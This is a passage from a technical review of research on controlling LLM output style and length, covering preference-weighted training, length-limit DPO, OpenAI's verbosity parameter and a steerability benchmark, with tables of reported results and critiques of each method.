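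This test used the same reward model that had selected the training responses, so a higher score could reflect better answers or a closer fit to that model's mistakes. The results were less favorable on an independent test, AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares answers to 805 prompts with reference answers. The new model beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo has different preferences from their reward model. A judge that tends to favor longer answers may also have penalized the settings meant to produce short ones.

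The win over SteerLM is weak evidence that weights work better than values, because the two models were trained differently. The new model trained for four rounds, each time on the best of many newly sampled responses, while the SteerLM model trained once on existing responses. Quark had already shown how much fresh samples can help, and a fair comparison would have given both models the same number of rounds.

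The requests were not equivalent either. For each of five verbosity values, Wang and colleagues asked SteerLM for the highest helpfulness score that any UltraFeedback response had at that value. A score that one response achieved on an easy prompt may be impossible to reach on most other prompts. SteerLM may have done badly for the reason the researchers gave, but the experiment can't separate that reason from SteerLM's lack of further training.

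The range of settings was also narrow. The reward model had ten outputs, including one for complexity, but the researchers steered only helpfulness and verbosity. They never gave verbosity a positive weight, because they expected training for helpfulness to make answers longer anyway. As a result, no setting suits a user who wants more detail than the most helpful answer contains. They also didn't train on vectors that weighted brevity above helpfulness, and RLHFlow advises against a helpfulness weight below 71 out of 100.

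According to the paper, the method's main limitation is that it depends on the reward model. If that model fails to detect harmful content, the chat model may learn to produce it.

### Rewards-in-Context: turning weights back into values

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) lets users choose weights but, much like SteerLM, trains the model on scores. Before SFT, reward models score every response in the dataset, and each response's scores go into its prompt. The scores are normalized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then rounded to one decimal place. At inference, a formula converts the user's weights, which are nonnegative and sum to 1, into the scores to request.

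With N attributes, the formula requests the maximum score for any attribute whose weight is at least 1/N. For a smaller weight w, it requests

minimum + N · w · (maximum − minimum)

Yang and colleagues set the minimum and maximum at about −4 and 4. For helpfulness and humor, that gives these requests:

| Weights for helpfulness and humor | Requested helpfulness | Requested humor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 4.0 | −4.0 |
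| 0.8 and 0.2 | 4.0 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | −0.8 | 4.0 |

Each requested score is one that its reward model could plausibly give, but the combination may still be infeasible. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about one response in 30,000 reaches 4.0 on a single attribute, and equal weights mean requesting 4.0 on both. The formula also doesn't depend on the prompt. The requested scores work more like a push in the right direction than a target, as when users of Decision Transformers ask for more reward than is possible in a game. A simpler formula that turned equal weights into 0.0 on both attributes gave worse results, which makes sense because 0.0 corresponds to an average answer.

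In directional preference alignment, (1, 0) also means that verbosity doesn't matter, whereas a zero weight in Rewards-in-Context sets the target to the lowest possible score. This probably explains some odd outputs from a test that traded harmlessness against helpfulness. With all the weight on harmlessness, the target for helpfulness was as low as possible, and the model often replied that it didn't understand the question.

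Gu and colleagues criticize the formula for treating all large weights alike. With two attributes, the smaller weight still distinguishes one preference from another. But with three, weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 produce the same request as 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Yang and colleagues also tried making each requested score depend on the exact weight. This version would avoid the problem, and it performed about equally well on two attributes.

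After the first stage of SFT, the model can write new responses to requests near the limit of what is possible. The program discards responses that fall below a threshold on every attribute, and the model trains on the rest. Yang and colleagues needed this extra stage for only some of their tasks.

The Rewards-in-Context paper fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and compared its method with two alternatives: training a separate RLHF model for each set of weights, and averaging the parameters of specialized models. On humor and helpfulness, Rewards-in-Context had the best trade-off curve without any extra stage. It also used much less compute. For two attributes and five sets of weights, the separate RLHF models took 1,477 GPU hours, compared with 54 for the basic version of Rewards-in-Context and 153 with two extra rounds. The humor scores came from an off-the-shelf classifier that had also labelled the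 training data, so they don't show whether people would find the answers funnier.

The method failed to produce a clear trade-off curve in the experiment most relevant to style, in which Yang and colleagues tried to control the verbosity and complexity of summaries of Reddit posts. They measured verbosity in characters and complexity by Flesch–Kincaid grade. They suggest that the model learned mainly to follow one score and ignored the other because the two were correlated in the training data (r = 0.35).

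A correlation of 0.35 seems too low to explain the failure alone. If half the summaries were long and half were complex, about a third would be either long and simple or short and complex. The choice of measures may also have contributed. The prompt asked for a one-sentence summary, and the Flesch–Kincaid formula gives longer sentences a higher grade, so adding words to a single sentence tends to raise both scores. With all the weight on complexity and none on verbosity, the model had to write the shortest possible sentence with the highest possible grade. That target may have been infeasible, even though the weights were meant to avoid infeasible targets.

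### Controllable Preference Optimization: rewarding closeness to a level

Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, keep SteerLM's explicit levels but change the training objective. Users can set a level for some attributes and leave the rest open. If pᵢ is a response's rating on attribute i and cᵢ is the requested level, the attribute contributes

gᵢ = −λᵢ |pᵢ − cᵢ| if the user set a level, and gᵢ = pᵢ otherwise

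The total reward is a weighted sum of these terms. A response loses points for going above or below a requested level and gains points for doing well on everything else.

This reward can select the medium-length answer that no preference vector could. Suppose a user asks for verbosity 50 and leaves helpfulness open. If both terms count equally, each answer scores its helpfulness minus its distance from 50:

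- A scores 70 − 30 = 40.
- D scores 50 − 0 = 50.
- C scores 40 − 35 = 5.

The reward also works when no answer has the requested level. If the user asks for verbosity 0, C scores highest because it comes closest. But the result depends on λ. If closeness counted half as much, A would win the first comparison with 55 points, despite being 30 points too verbose.

Training has two stages. The first is attribute-conditioned SFT with tags such as "Helpfulness: 5". The second is a form of DPO in which the preferred response in each pair depends on the requested score. For example, if the user asks for helpfulness 2, a response rated 2 is preferred over one rated 5, whereas ordinary DPO always favors the one rated 5.

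Guo and colleagues applied this to Mistral-7B and tested every level of helpfulness from 1 to 5, which earlier work on trained labels had rarely done. GPT-4 scored the answers to MT-Bench questions from 1 to 10:

| Requested helpfulness | SFT with tags only | SFT with tags, then ordinary DPO | SFT with tags, then DPO that depends on the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.48 | 6.46 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 6.53 | 2.12 |
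| 3 | 6.11 | 6.51 | 5.33 |
| 4 | 6.50 | 6.81 | 6.87 |
| 5 | 6.63 | 6.83 | 6.92 |

SFT with tags gave moderate control, with a range of 2.2 points. Ordinary DPO cut the range to 0.4, so adding a standard preference-training stage to a steerable model could remove most of the steering. The new objective widened the range to 5.6 points without lowering the top score.

The scores rise very unevenly, by 3.2 points from level 2 to 3 but by almost nothing from level 4 to 5. The requests and scores use different scales, so the steering error depends on how levels are matched to scores. If level 1 should score 1, level 5 should score 10, and the others should be evenly spaced, then levels 1 and 3 are within 0.3 points of their targets, but level 5 is 3.1 points too low. The model may not have been capable of better answers. Honesty scores rose less consistently, with answers at level 3 scoring lower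 (6.32) than answers at level 2 (6.86).

Changing one tag also had large effects on other attributes. When the researchers asked for maximum helpfulness, the model scored 7.11 for helpfulness and 3.37 for harmlessness. When they asked for maximum harmlessness, helpfulness fell to 4.09 and harmlessness rose to 7.30. Some conflict between the two is unavoidable on the harmlessness benchmark, which consists of attempts to make the model misbehave. But helpfulness was measured on a separate benchmark of mostly ordinary questions, where being harmless rarely requires a less helpful answer.

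The paper's headline average of 7.69 across helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness doesn't reflect these side effects, because it uses the best tag for each benchmark. With a single tag throughout, the average was between 5.92 and 6.71, no better than the strongest baseline with the same data (6.71). Guo and colleagues acknowledge that one tag can't suit every situation.

They tested only helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and few people would ask for a less honest answer. A reward for closeness to the requested level seems better suited to verbosity, complexity or formality, where a middle level is a normal request.

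### Later systems and humor

Humor is the style attribute that recurs in the 2026 successors. *One Model for All* (2026) conditions a single model on weights for humor and helpfulness. In one example, where a user seems to want advice about a dangerous creature, the model suggests approaching slowly or distracting the creature with food when all the weight is on helpfulness. With all the weight on humor, it answers, "I'd recommend wearing a really big hat." With equal weights, it recommends magical enchantments, which could be a joke or ordinary advice for a fantasy game. The researchers consider these answers well matched to the weights, but the equal-weight answer shows how hard it is to judge whether a response is half humorous.

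*Which Preferences to Train On?* (October 2026) writes the weights as percentages in plain English, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." The system prompt also defines each objective. It defines humor partly as being "brief and casual" and asking quick clarifying questions, so a user who raised the humor percentage would also be asking for shorter, less formal answers.

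## Verbosity and length controls, from research models to OpenAI's API

Length gives the clearest test of whether a model hits a target, because counting words requires no rater or rating model. If a user asks for 200 words and gets 260, the steering error is 60 words. Humor is harder to measure because people can disagree about whether an answer is half humorous.

### Length and verbosity

Length is the number of words, tokens or characters in a response. Verbosity, in the strict sense, is text beyond what the content needs. Different questions need different amounts of text, so a user who sets one length for every question will get padding in some answers and omissions in others.

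Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured verbosity in this strict sense. They collected 304 prompts that need only a very short answer, and for each one they wrote the shortest answer that was still correct and clear. For "What is the largest planet in our solar system?" it is "Jupiter". The score on each prompt is

excess = max(0, characters in the response − characters in the shortest sufficient answer)

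The prompts fall into three groups: unclear messages such as "help", factual questions, and requests for a single line of code. The overall score is the average of the three group medians. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest score of 76 models, with 22.7 extra characters. GPT-5.2 scored 86.8, but its medians varied widely, from 190 on unclear messages to 21 on code. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, although the correlation with release date was weak (0.21).

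These scores measure how models write when nobody asks for brevity. The method also requires people to agree on the shortest sufficient answer, which is possible when the question asks for a planet's name but not when it asks for career advice. Most research on control uses length alone instead.

### Training on length limits

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) observes that many prompts don't specify how long the response should be. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on where the user will read it. The paper addresses this by stating a limit at the start of the prompt, such as "Answer the following instruction using 150 words or less."

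The paper tests existing models on 802 AlpacaEval prompts with added length limits. Each limit was the length of the shortest answer that GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus or Mistral Large had given to the original prompt, so it was strict but possible to meet. The paper also reports how often answers exceeded these lengths when the prompt gave no limit.

| Model | Over the limit, no limit in the prompt | Over the limit, limit in the prompt |
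|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 91.1% | 46.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 77.1% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 77.8% | 39.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 57.8% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 88.6% | 7.0% |

All the models responded to the limit, but most did not shorten their answers enough. The smallest model in the table followed the limits best, so general ability did not determine the result. These models are more than two years old, and the figures are useful mainly as a baseline for the training method. The measure is also crude, because an answer one word too long counts the same as one 300 words too long.

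The training method starts from ordinary pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Yuan and colleagues drop pairs whose responses differ in length by fewer than 10 words. They then make two new pairs from each remaining pair by adding different length limits to the prompt.

Suppose the preferred response has 180 words and the rejected one has 90. The first new prompt has a limit of 190 words, which both responses meet, so the 180-word response is still preferred. The second has a random limit between 90 and 180, such as 120. The 180-word response exceeds this limit, so the 90-word response becomes preferred.

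If the shorter response was already preferred, it stays preferred in both new pairs. In one, the limit is 10 words above the length of the longer response, and in the other, the limit falls between the two lengths.

The researchers applied this to 3,200 pairs from Open Assistant and obtained 5,954 new ones. Their rule should reverse the order once for each of the 1,894 pairs in which the preferred response was longer. The paper reports 1,083 reversals, which is its count of pairs in which the preferred response was shorter, so it probably swaps the two figures. Either way, the training data includes many cases where the better answer loses because it is too long. Controllable Preference Optimization reverses preferences in the same way.

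Finally, Yuan and colleagues trained models with DPO on both the original and new pairs, so that the models would work with or without a length limit. They compared these models with ones trained by DPO on the original pairs alone. A GPT-4 judge compared each answer with the shortest of the three reference answers, and any answer over the limit lost automatically.

| Starting model | Over the limit, ordinary DPO | Over the limit, DPO with limits | Win rate, ordinary DPO | Win rate, DPO with limits |
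|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base | 65.8% | 7.1% | 4.6% | 13.6% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 15.1% | 2.7% | 10.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 58.1% | 6.1% | 5.0% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7.1% | 3.1% | 25.1% | 25.6% |

Most of the gain in win rate comes from meeting the length limit more often. For the Llama 2 base model, ordinary DPO won 4.6% of all comparisons but met the limit in only 34.2% of them, so its win rate among answers within the limit was about 13.5%. With limits in the training data, that rate was 14.6%. For the Llama 3 base model, the two rates were 11.9% and 11.8%. Training on limits therefore seems to have improved length control with little effect on quality, though this comparison is rough because the models being compared met the limit on different prompts.

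After training with limits, Llama 3 8B Instruct's violations fell by more than half while its average answer grew from 143 words to 161, so it wasn't meeting the limits by always writing very little. Yuan and colleagues also tested a version of DPO that penalizes long responses in general. With the stronger of two penalties, the Llama 2 base model still broke 45.0% of the limits. Penalizing length in general shortens answers that were already short enough and doesn't teach the model to follow the limit in the prompt.

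The Llama 2 model trained with limits also handled limits much stricter than the 50 to 300 words typical of its training data. The researchers cut every limit to a tenth of its original value, which put nearly all of them below 50 words. The model broke fewer than 10% of these limits, while a model trained with ordinary DPO broke nearly all of them.

Yuan and colleagues trained and tested on a single wording of the request and did not cover minimum lengths. An upper limit is also easier to meet than an exact target, because any answer below it counts as a success.

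### L1: rewarding an exact token count

In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a reasoning model to aim for an exact number of tokens. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. These steps cost money and take time, and users had no reliable way to specify how many they wanted.

The researchers added a request such as "Think for 1000 tokens." to each of about 40,000 math problems, choosing the number at random between 100 and 4,000. They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, using this reward:

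reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |tokens requested − tokens written|

The penalty has the same form as the closeness term in Controllable Preference Optimization, but here a program can count the tokens, so no rating is needed. If the request is for 1,000 tokens, a correct answer of 1,500 tokens scores 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, and a wrong answer of exactly 1,000 tokens scores 0. A wrong answer of the right length would score higher than a correct one only if the correct one missed the target by more than 3,300 tokens, so the penalty mostly affects which of several correct answers scores highest.

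A second version of the model treats the number as a maximum. A correct answer exactly at the limit earns a reward of 0.5, a shorter one earns more, and a longer one earns less. This encourages the model to finish early on easy problems.

Aggarwal and Welleck report a mean length error of about 3% on math problems. They average the response lengths before comparing them with the requested length, so responses of 800 and 1,200 tokens to a 1,000-token request give a mean error of zero. The paper's appendix adds the root-mean-square (RMS) error, which squares each miss before averaging so that misses in opposite directions can't cancel.

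| Questions | Mean error | RMS error | Mean error after more training | RMS error after more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 3.0% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| Other reasoning tests | 21.2% | 31.4% | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| General knowledge | 40.5% | 42.6% | 23.6% | 33.5% |

The RMS error better indicates how far a single response typically falls from the target. On math, the model hit the target on average, but individual responses varied considerably around it. Another 500 steps of training cut that variation by nearly half without changing the mean error.

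On general knowledge, the two original figures are almost the same, which suggests that most responses missed in the same direction. The misses were larger for long requests, which the researchers explain by noting that these questions mostly don't need long reasoning. The model probably stopped early. That fails to follow the target, but it is nearly impossible to reason about a simple fact for 3,600 tokens without padding.

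L1's length control also affects correctness, as the researchers intended. In one example, the model has to add 104,976 and 186,624. With 512 tokens it gets 391,600, and its final answer is wrong. With 3,600 tokens it gets the correct sum, 291,600, and solves the problem. Words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as common in 4,096-token responses as in 512-token ones.

L1 is evidence about precise length control but not about answer style, because its token count covers the reasoning and the final solution together. At longer settings, most of the extra tokens went into reasoning. A person who wanted a shorter explanation of the same quality would need a different control.

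### Length control in 2026

*LIFEBench* (2025) found that many ordinary chat models could follow moderate length instructions, but most still struggled with very short and very long ones. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently wrote enough when asked for 8,192 words, the longest length tested. Models designed to write long texts tended to write too much when asked for short ones.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, traced part of the problem to counting. They gave models with 4 to 8 billion parameters their own summaries and asked how long each one was. The estimates were less accurate for longer summaries. A model that can't accurately estimate how much it has written will have difficulty stopping at the right point.

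The researchers' solution is a program that pauses the model after each sentence, counts the text so far and inserts the total before the model continues. They tested it with and without further training.

The training used the same relabelling idea as Quark and the last step of SteerLM. The model first answered questions with randomly chosen length targets, which it often missed. The researchers then replaced each target with a number close to the answer's actual length.

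The results below are for Qwen3-8B on everyday questions, with target lengths between 100 and 400 words. Another language model scored the answers' quality.

| Method | Within 10 words of the target | Average error | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length stated in the prompt | 14.7% | 46.1 words | 8.06 |
| SFT on relabelled answers | 24.9% | 27.7 words | 8.08 |
| Running count, no training | 56.3% | 20.9 words | 7.50 |
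| SFT with the running count | 53.9% | 14.1 words | 8.07 |

The running count helped more than training did. Without training, it also reduced quality, because the model sometimes wrote just to reach the target. Training with the count restored quality and reduced the average error further, but nearly half the answers still missed the target by more than 10 words.

SFT without the running count made the model worse at writing a requested number of sentences, even though the training data included such requests. The share of answers with exactly the right number fell from 48.7% to 19.2%. The trained model that received a running count reached 78.6%.

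These are small models, so the results don't show how well the strongest models of 2026 would follow the same requests. The method also pauses after every sentence, which makes it harder to generate many users' answers in one batch.

*LACONIC* (2026) trains a reasoning model towards a token budget that the developer sets. During training, the penalty for excess length adjusts automatically until the average response fits the budget. The paper reports that responses became shorter without losing accuracy. Because the budget applies to the average over all prompts, the method gives the developer a model that costs less to run but does not let each user choose a length. The researchers tested it only on models trained for math reasoning and leave dialogue and summarization to future work.

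### OpenAI's verbosity setting

In August 2025, OpenAI added a `verbosity` parameter to its commercial API. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), the parameter accepts low, medium (the default) or high and helps steer the default length of answers. Developers set it separately from the prompt, so they can change it without rewriting their instructions.

OpenAI's verbosity setting does not guarantee an exact length, and explicit instructions take priority over it. If the user asks for a five-paragraph essay, the answer should have five paragraphs at every setting, though the paragraphs may be longer or shorter. In SteerLM, by contrast, a low humor value overrode a request for a joke.

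The announcement shows three answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" A second document, OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*, gives token counts for a poem about a boy and his dog and for a program that sorts a million numbers. GPT-5 mini wrote the poem and the program once per setting.

| Setting | Sky answer, approximate words | Poem, tokens | Sorting program, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
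| Low | 87 | 560 | 575 |
| Medium | 95 | 849 | 943 |
| High | 267 | 1,288 | 2,381 |

The token count rises by a factor of 2.3 for the poem and 4.1 for the program between low and high verbosity. The poem's visible text grows proportionally more than its token count, from about 190 words to 740. A 190-word poem needs only about 250 tokens, so the counts probably include roughly 300 tokens of hidden reasoning for each poem, which makes them a poor guide to the length of the visible text.

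The steps between settings are also uneven. The low and medium sky answers differ in length by only eight words, and the main change is that medium puts part of the explanation in a bulleted list. The high answer has headings and also covers polarized sunglasses and the color of the Martian sky. Even the low answer explains why the sky isn't violet and why sunsets are red, which the user didn't ask about, so a low setting doesn't necessarily produce the shortest sufficient answer.

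The setting changed more than length in the programming example too. At low, the model wrote a plain script, while at high it wrote a program with command-line options and a choice of two sorting libraries, followed by usage notes. A developer who chose high just to get a fuller explanation would also have received a more complicated program.

OpenAI concludes from these examples that the parameter reliably changes length and depth while preserving correctness. But one output per setting is too few to show reliability, and the guide reports no test of correctness. A proper test would run many prompts several times at each setting and measure visible word count, accuracy and formatting.

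According to OpenAI's help page on response length, verbosity "influences detail level but not hard limits." A separate parameter caps the number of tokens, but it only cuts the response off and doesn't help the model finish its point within the limit. No parameter sets a minimum length. For an exact length, the page recommends specifying it in the prompt, as in "Write a 50-word summary."

If answers are too long, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Troubleshooting Guide* also suggests lowering the verbosity setting or adding an instruction to the system prompt, the text that a developer places before the conversation. Its sample instruction asks for readable code with clear names and "high verbosity for writing code". A developer could combine this instruction with the low setting to get brief explanations and readable programs, since a single value can't control the two separately.

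### Training or added instructions

None of these four OpenAI documents explains how the company made the model respond to the verbosity value. OpenAI could have trained GPT-5 on responses labelled by length, as in attribute-conditioned SFT, or rewarded it for matching the value during reinforcement learning. It could also convert the value into an instruction that a model could follow without special training. The documents' examples would look much the same under all three methods.

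In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, one developer reported that the low verbosity setting had no effect on GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off. Another user disagreed and posted what they claimed was hidden text that OpenAI adds to the prompt. In this text, which is unverified, verbosity is a number from 1 to 10, where low is 1, medium is 2 and high is 5.

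If the reply is right, the verbosity setting is similar to SteerLM's attribute string. The small gap between 1 and 2 would also fit the small difference between the low and medium sky answers, although those came from the earlier GPT-5. But we can't tell from a number in the prompt whether OpenAI trained the model to use it. The complaint is also anecdotal and doesn't include how often the setting failed.

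The same reply describes a fixed instruction to be concise and add depth only when asked. An instruction like that could make low and medium harder to tell apart by pushing both towards short answers.

Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic used a written instruction for a similar purpose in Claude 3's 2024 system prompt, which told the model to be concise on very simple questions and thorough on complex ones. Unlike a fixed word limit, this instruction lets the length vary with the question, but it leaves the amount of detail up to the model. At the time, the researchers knew of no systematic evaluation of such prompts.

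For strict formatting, GPT-5 instead lets developers supply a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. The model's input to a tool must then follow the grammar, which can guarantee a valid database query, for example. This works because a program can check a string against the rules, but no comparable rule defines a warm or formal reply.

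## A test of whether models change one attribute at a time

OpenAI's verbosity setting changed a program's complexity as well as its length. Most of the experiments so far would have missed this because they measured only the requested attribute and perhaps overall quality. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that also measures the attributes a user wants left alone.

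The test asks a model to rewrite an existing passage, so every request has a starting point. Chang and colleagues sampled all combinations of changes evenly instead of taking requests from chat logs. People often want text that is more formal and longer but rarely want it more formal and shorter, so a model that always changed formality and length together could do well on common requests.

An earlier workshop paper, *Measuring Steerability in Large Language Models* (Chang et al., 2024), had already attributed poor control to side effects. The full study appeared at the AI conference AAAI in March 2026, but the newest models it tested date from early 2025. They include GPT-4.1, o3-mini, Llama 3.3, Qwen3 and small versions of DeepSeek-R1.

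### Four attributes and their formulas

The researchers chose attributes that a program can calculate, so that a rating model's mistakes would not look like steering errors. They collected 8,303 passages from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and summaries of TV episodes. They then rescaled each attribute so that the middle 95% of the passages' scores ran from 0 to 1.

| Attribute | Formula | Value at 0 | Value at 1 |
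|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | Flesch–Kincaid grade: 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59 | 2.8 | 12.9 |
| Formality | Heylighen–Dewaele score: (F − I + 100) / 2 | 40.4 | 69.1 |
| Lexical diversity | Average number of words before repetition passes a set threshold | 44.8 | 128.5 |
| Length | Number of words | 78 | 1,509 |

In the formality score, F is the percentage of words that are nouns, adjectives, prepositions or articles, and I is the percentage that are pronouns, verbs, adverbs or interjections. The idea is that informal language relies more on context, as in "he did it there".

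Reading difficulty and formality can vary separately under these formulas. "The dog is on the mat in the hall" has a reading grade of about −0.3 and a formality score of about 89, so it counts as extremely easy and extremely formal. Few readers would call it formal, though, so a formula can differ greatly from what people mean by the word.

The main test has 64 passages with 32 requests each, for a total of 2,048 requests. Each request changes three of the four attributes by between 0.1 and 0.7 and leaves the fourth unchanged. A change of 0.1 is about one school grade or 143 words.

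The prompt describes these changes in words, with "slightly" for less than 0.2, "much" for more than 0.5, and no modifier in between. It also tells the model to change nothing else, even if the result sounds awkward. The researchers grouped changes into the same three sizes for the reported scores, so a model that should make a text more formal by 0.3 loses no points if it makes it more formal by 0.45.

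### Steering error, miscalibration and orthogonality

Let s be the attribute values of the source text, t the target values and o the values of the output. The three measures are:

steering error = ‖t − o‖

miscalibration = ‖part of (t − o) along the requested direction‖ / ‖t − s‖

orthogonality = ‖part of (t − o) at right angles to the requested direction‖ / ‖o − s‖

The double bars mean the length of a vector, and the requested direction runs from s to t. Miscalibration is measured relative to the size of the change the user requested, and orthogonality relative to the size of the change the model made.

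Suppose a passage has reading difficulty 0.4 and formality 0.4. A user wants difficulty 0.7 with the same formality, so the target is (0.7, 0.4). The model produces (0.6, 0.6). In the original units, the user wanted to raise the reading level from grade 6.8 to grade 9.9 but got grade 8.9. The formality score also rose, from 51.9 to 57.6.

- The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22.
- Miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.33, because the model delivered two-thirds of the requested change.
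- Orthogonality is 0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.71, because the text became more formal by as much as it became harder.

A model that copies the source makes none of the requested change, so its miscalibration is 1, but its orthogonality is 0, which looks perfect. A rewrite at (0.41, 0.41) has the same orthogonality as the rewrite in the example, although its side effect is only 0.01. Orthogonality is therefore informative only alongside the other two measures.

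Orthogonality can also be high when no unrequested attribute has changed, if the model changes the requested attributes in the wrong proportion. If a user wants both difficulty and formality to rise by 0.3, and the model raises difficulty by 0.4 but leaves formality alone, orthogonality is again 0.71. Most requests in the main test involve three attributes, so its orthogonality scores combine this kind of error with changes to unrequested attributes.

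### Results for general models

GPT-4.1 had the lowest median steering error, 0.429, and Llama 3.3 70B had 0.452. Choosing the output values at random would give 0.770. The models were clearly following the requests, but an error of 0.452 is large. If the error were entirely in reading difficulty, the rewrite would be more than four school grades off.

Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some miscalibration was inevitable, because a model can't determine exactly how much change "slightly" or "much" means on their scale.

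Orthogonality improved much less. Llama 3.3 70B had the best median, 0.718, which corresponds to a change about 46 degrees away from the requested direction. A change in a random direction would have a median of about 0.91 with four attributes, so the best model did better than chance. In the other model families too, newer or larger models had lower miscalibration but similar orthogonality.

### Why harder text also became more formal

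To find out which attributes changed together, Chang and colleagues plotted Llama 3.3 70B's rewrites for requests that mentioned reading difficulty but not formality. When the model made a text harder to read, it usually made it more formal too.

This entanglement makes some requests easier to follow and others harder. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.404 when the request changed difficulty and formality in the same direction, as in "harder and more formal", and 0.535 when it changed them in opposite directions, as in "harder but less formal". GPT-4.1, Qwen3 32B and the larger DeepSeek model also did worse when the directions were opposite.

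Difficult writing is often formal, so a model could learn the link from its training data, as with the correlated labels in HelpSteer. To check whether the model itself also contributed, the researchers took Llama 3.1 8B's rewrites and statistically removed what the source text and the request could explain. Many of the remaining correlations between attributes had the opposite sign from those in the source passages, so the model was not simply preserving the links already in each passage.

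Chang and colleagues call this analysis preliminary. The passages are not the model's training data, so the comparison can't show whether the correlations came from pretraining, from later training for chat, or from both.

### Better prompts and repeated attempts

The researchers tried to fix this with clearer prompts, asking Llama 3.1 8B to plan its edits first, giving it concrete advice such as "reduce the use of contractions", and stating targets on a scale from 1 to 10. Adding advice and removing the instruction to change nothing else lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but orthogonality stayed high with every prompt.

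Telling the model to change nothing else reduced side effects a little, but it also made the model less likely to make the requested change. A user who relies on such an instruction may get a text that has barely changed.

Repeated sampling worked better. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N versions and a program keeps the one with the lowest steering error. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's error with one attempt. Llama's median orthogonality was 0.673, better than any model's with a single attempt. So even a small model can write better-targeted versions, though it rarely does.

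Further gains took many more attempts. Each doubling of N lowered the median error by at most 0.031, and the largest run used 128 attempts per request, or about 262,000 rewrites for the whole test. The program also needs an exact target value and a formula for each attribute. These are feasible for word count, but a user who wants a warmer reply can't supply either.

### Training directly on steering error

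If good rewrites are possible but rare, training should be able to make them more common. Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to try this on Llama 3.1 8B, with reading difficulty and formality as the only attributes. Each training request named one attribute to change, and the other was supposed to stay the same.

The model wrote 64 versions for each request, and the formulas measured their steering errors. The program kept the eight best and the eight worst. Training made low-error versions more probable and high-error versions less probable, and the adjustment was larger when the difference in error was larger. A penalty limited how far the model could drift from the original, as in RLHF.

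This reward is similar to L1's reward for matching a token count, but it also falls when the model changes the attribute it should leave alone. The training set had 3,072 requests, and a run took about a day and a half on four GPUs.

The researchers tested the trained model on 64 new passages with 16 requests each. They also trained two versions that optimized only one part of the error. The table gives means:

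| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on steering error cut that error by 60% and did much better than choosing from 128 attempts. Nearly all of the improvement came from the model changing passages by closer to the right amount. Before training, its miscalibration was 0.986, about the same as if it had copied every passage. Afterwards it was 0.294.

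Side effects did not fall as a share of the total change. Mean orthogonality rose slightly after training, from 0.147 to 0.160. The paper's text, including the version Chang and colleagues published at AAAI, gives the figure after training as 0.121, but the results table lists that number for the best of 128 attempts. The 0.160 also fits the paper's remark that orthogonality lagged behind the base model's.

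These means can't be compared with the main test's median of 0.718, because here the user changes one attribute and only one other can go wrong, while in the main test the user asks to change three of four attributes.

#### The effect of copying

Part of the reason for the lack of improvement is that the original model copied the passage word for word in 135 of the 1,024 cases (13.2%), which lowered its average orthogonality. If copies count as 0, leaving them out raises that average from 0.147 to about 0.169, slightly above the trained model's 0.160. So training may have reduced side effects a little among the texts that the original model did rewrite.

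The trained model never copied the source, and its rewrites shared much less wording with it. A larger total change can include a larger unrequested change even when the unrequested share stays the same. At an orthogonality of 0.16, a total change of 0.05 includes an unrequested change of 0.008, while a total change of 0.3 includes one of 0.048, or about half a school grade if it falls on reading difficulty.

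Individual rewrites also differed widely from the average. Before training, orthogonality had a mean of 0.147 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a standard deviation of 0.328, close to the maximum possible for that mean. Most rewrites must therefore have had almost no side effect, and perhaps one in seven changed mainly the wrong attribute.

The two partial rewards show why the measures need to be optimized together. The model trained only on orthogonality reduced it to 0.025, but its miscalibration of 1.463 was worse than copying would have given. The model trained only on miscalibration had more than twice the orthogonality of the original model, and even its miscalibration was worse than that of the model trained on the full error. Chang and colleagues suspect that this reward was too vague, because every level of formality earned the same reward when the request concerned only difficulty.

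#### Requests to change both attributes

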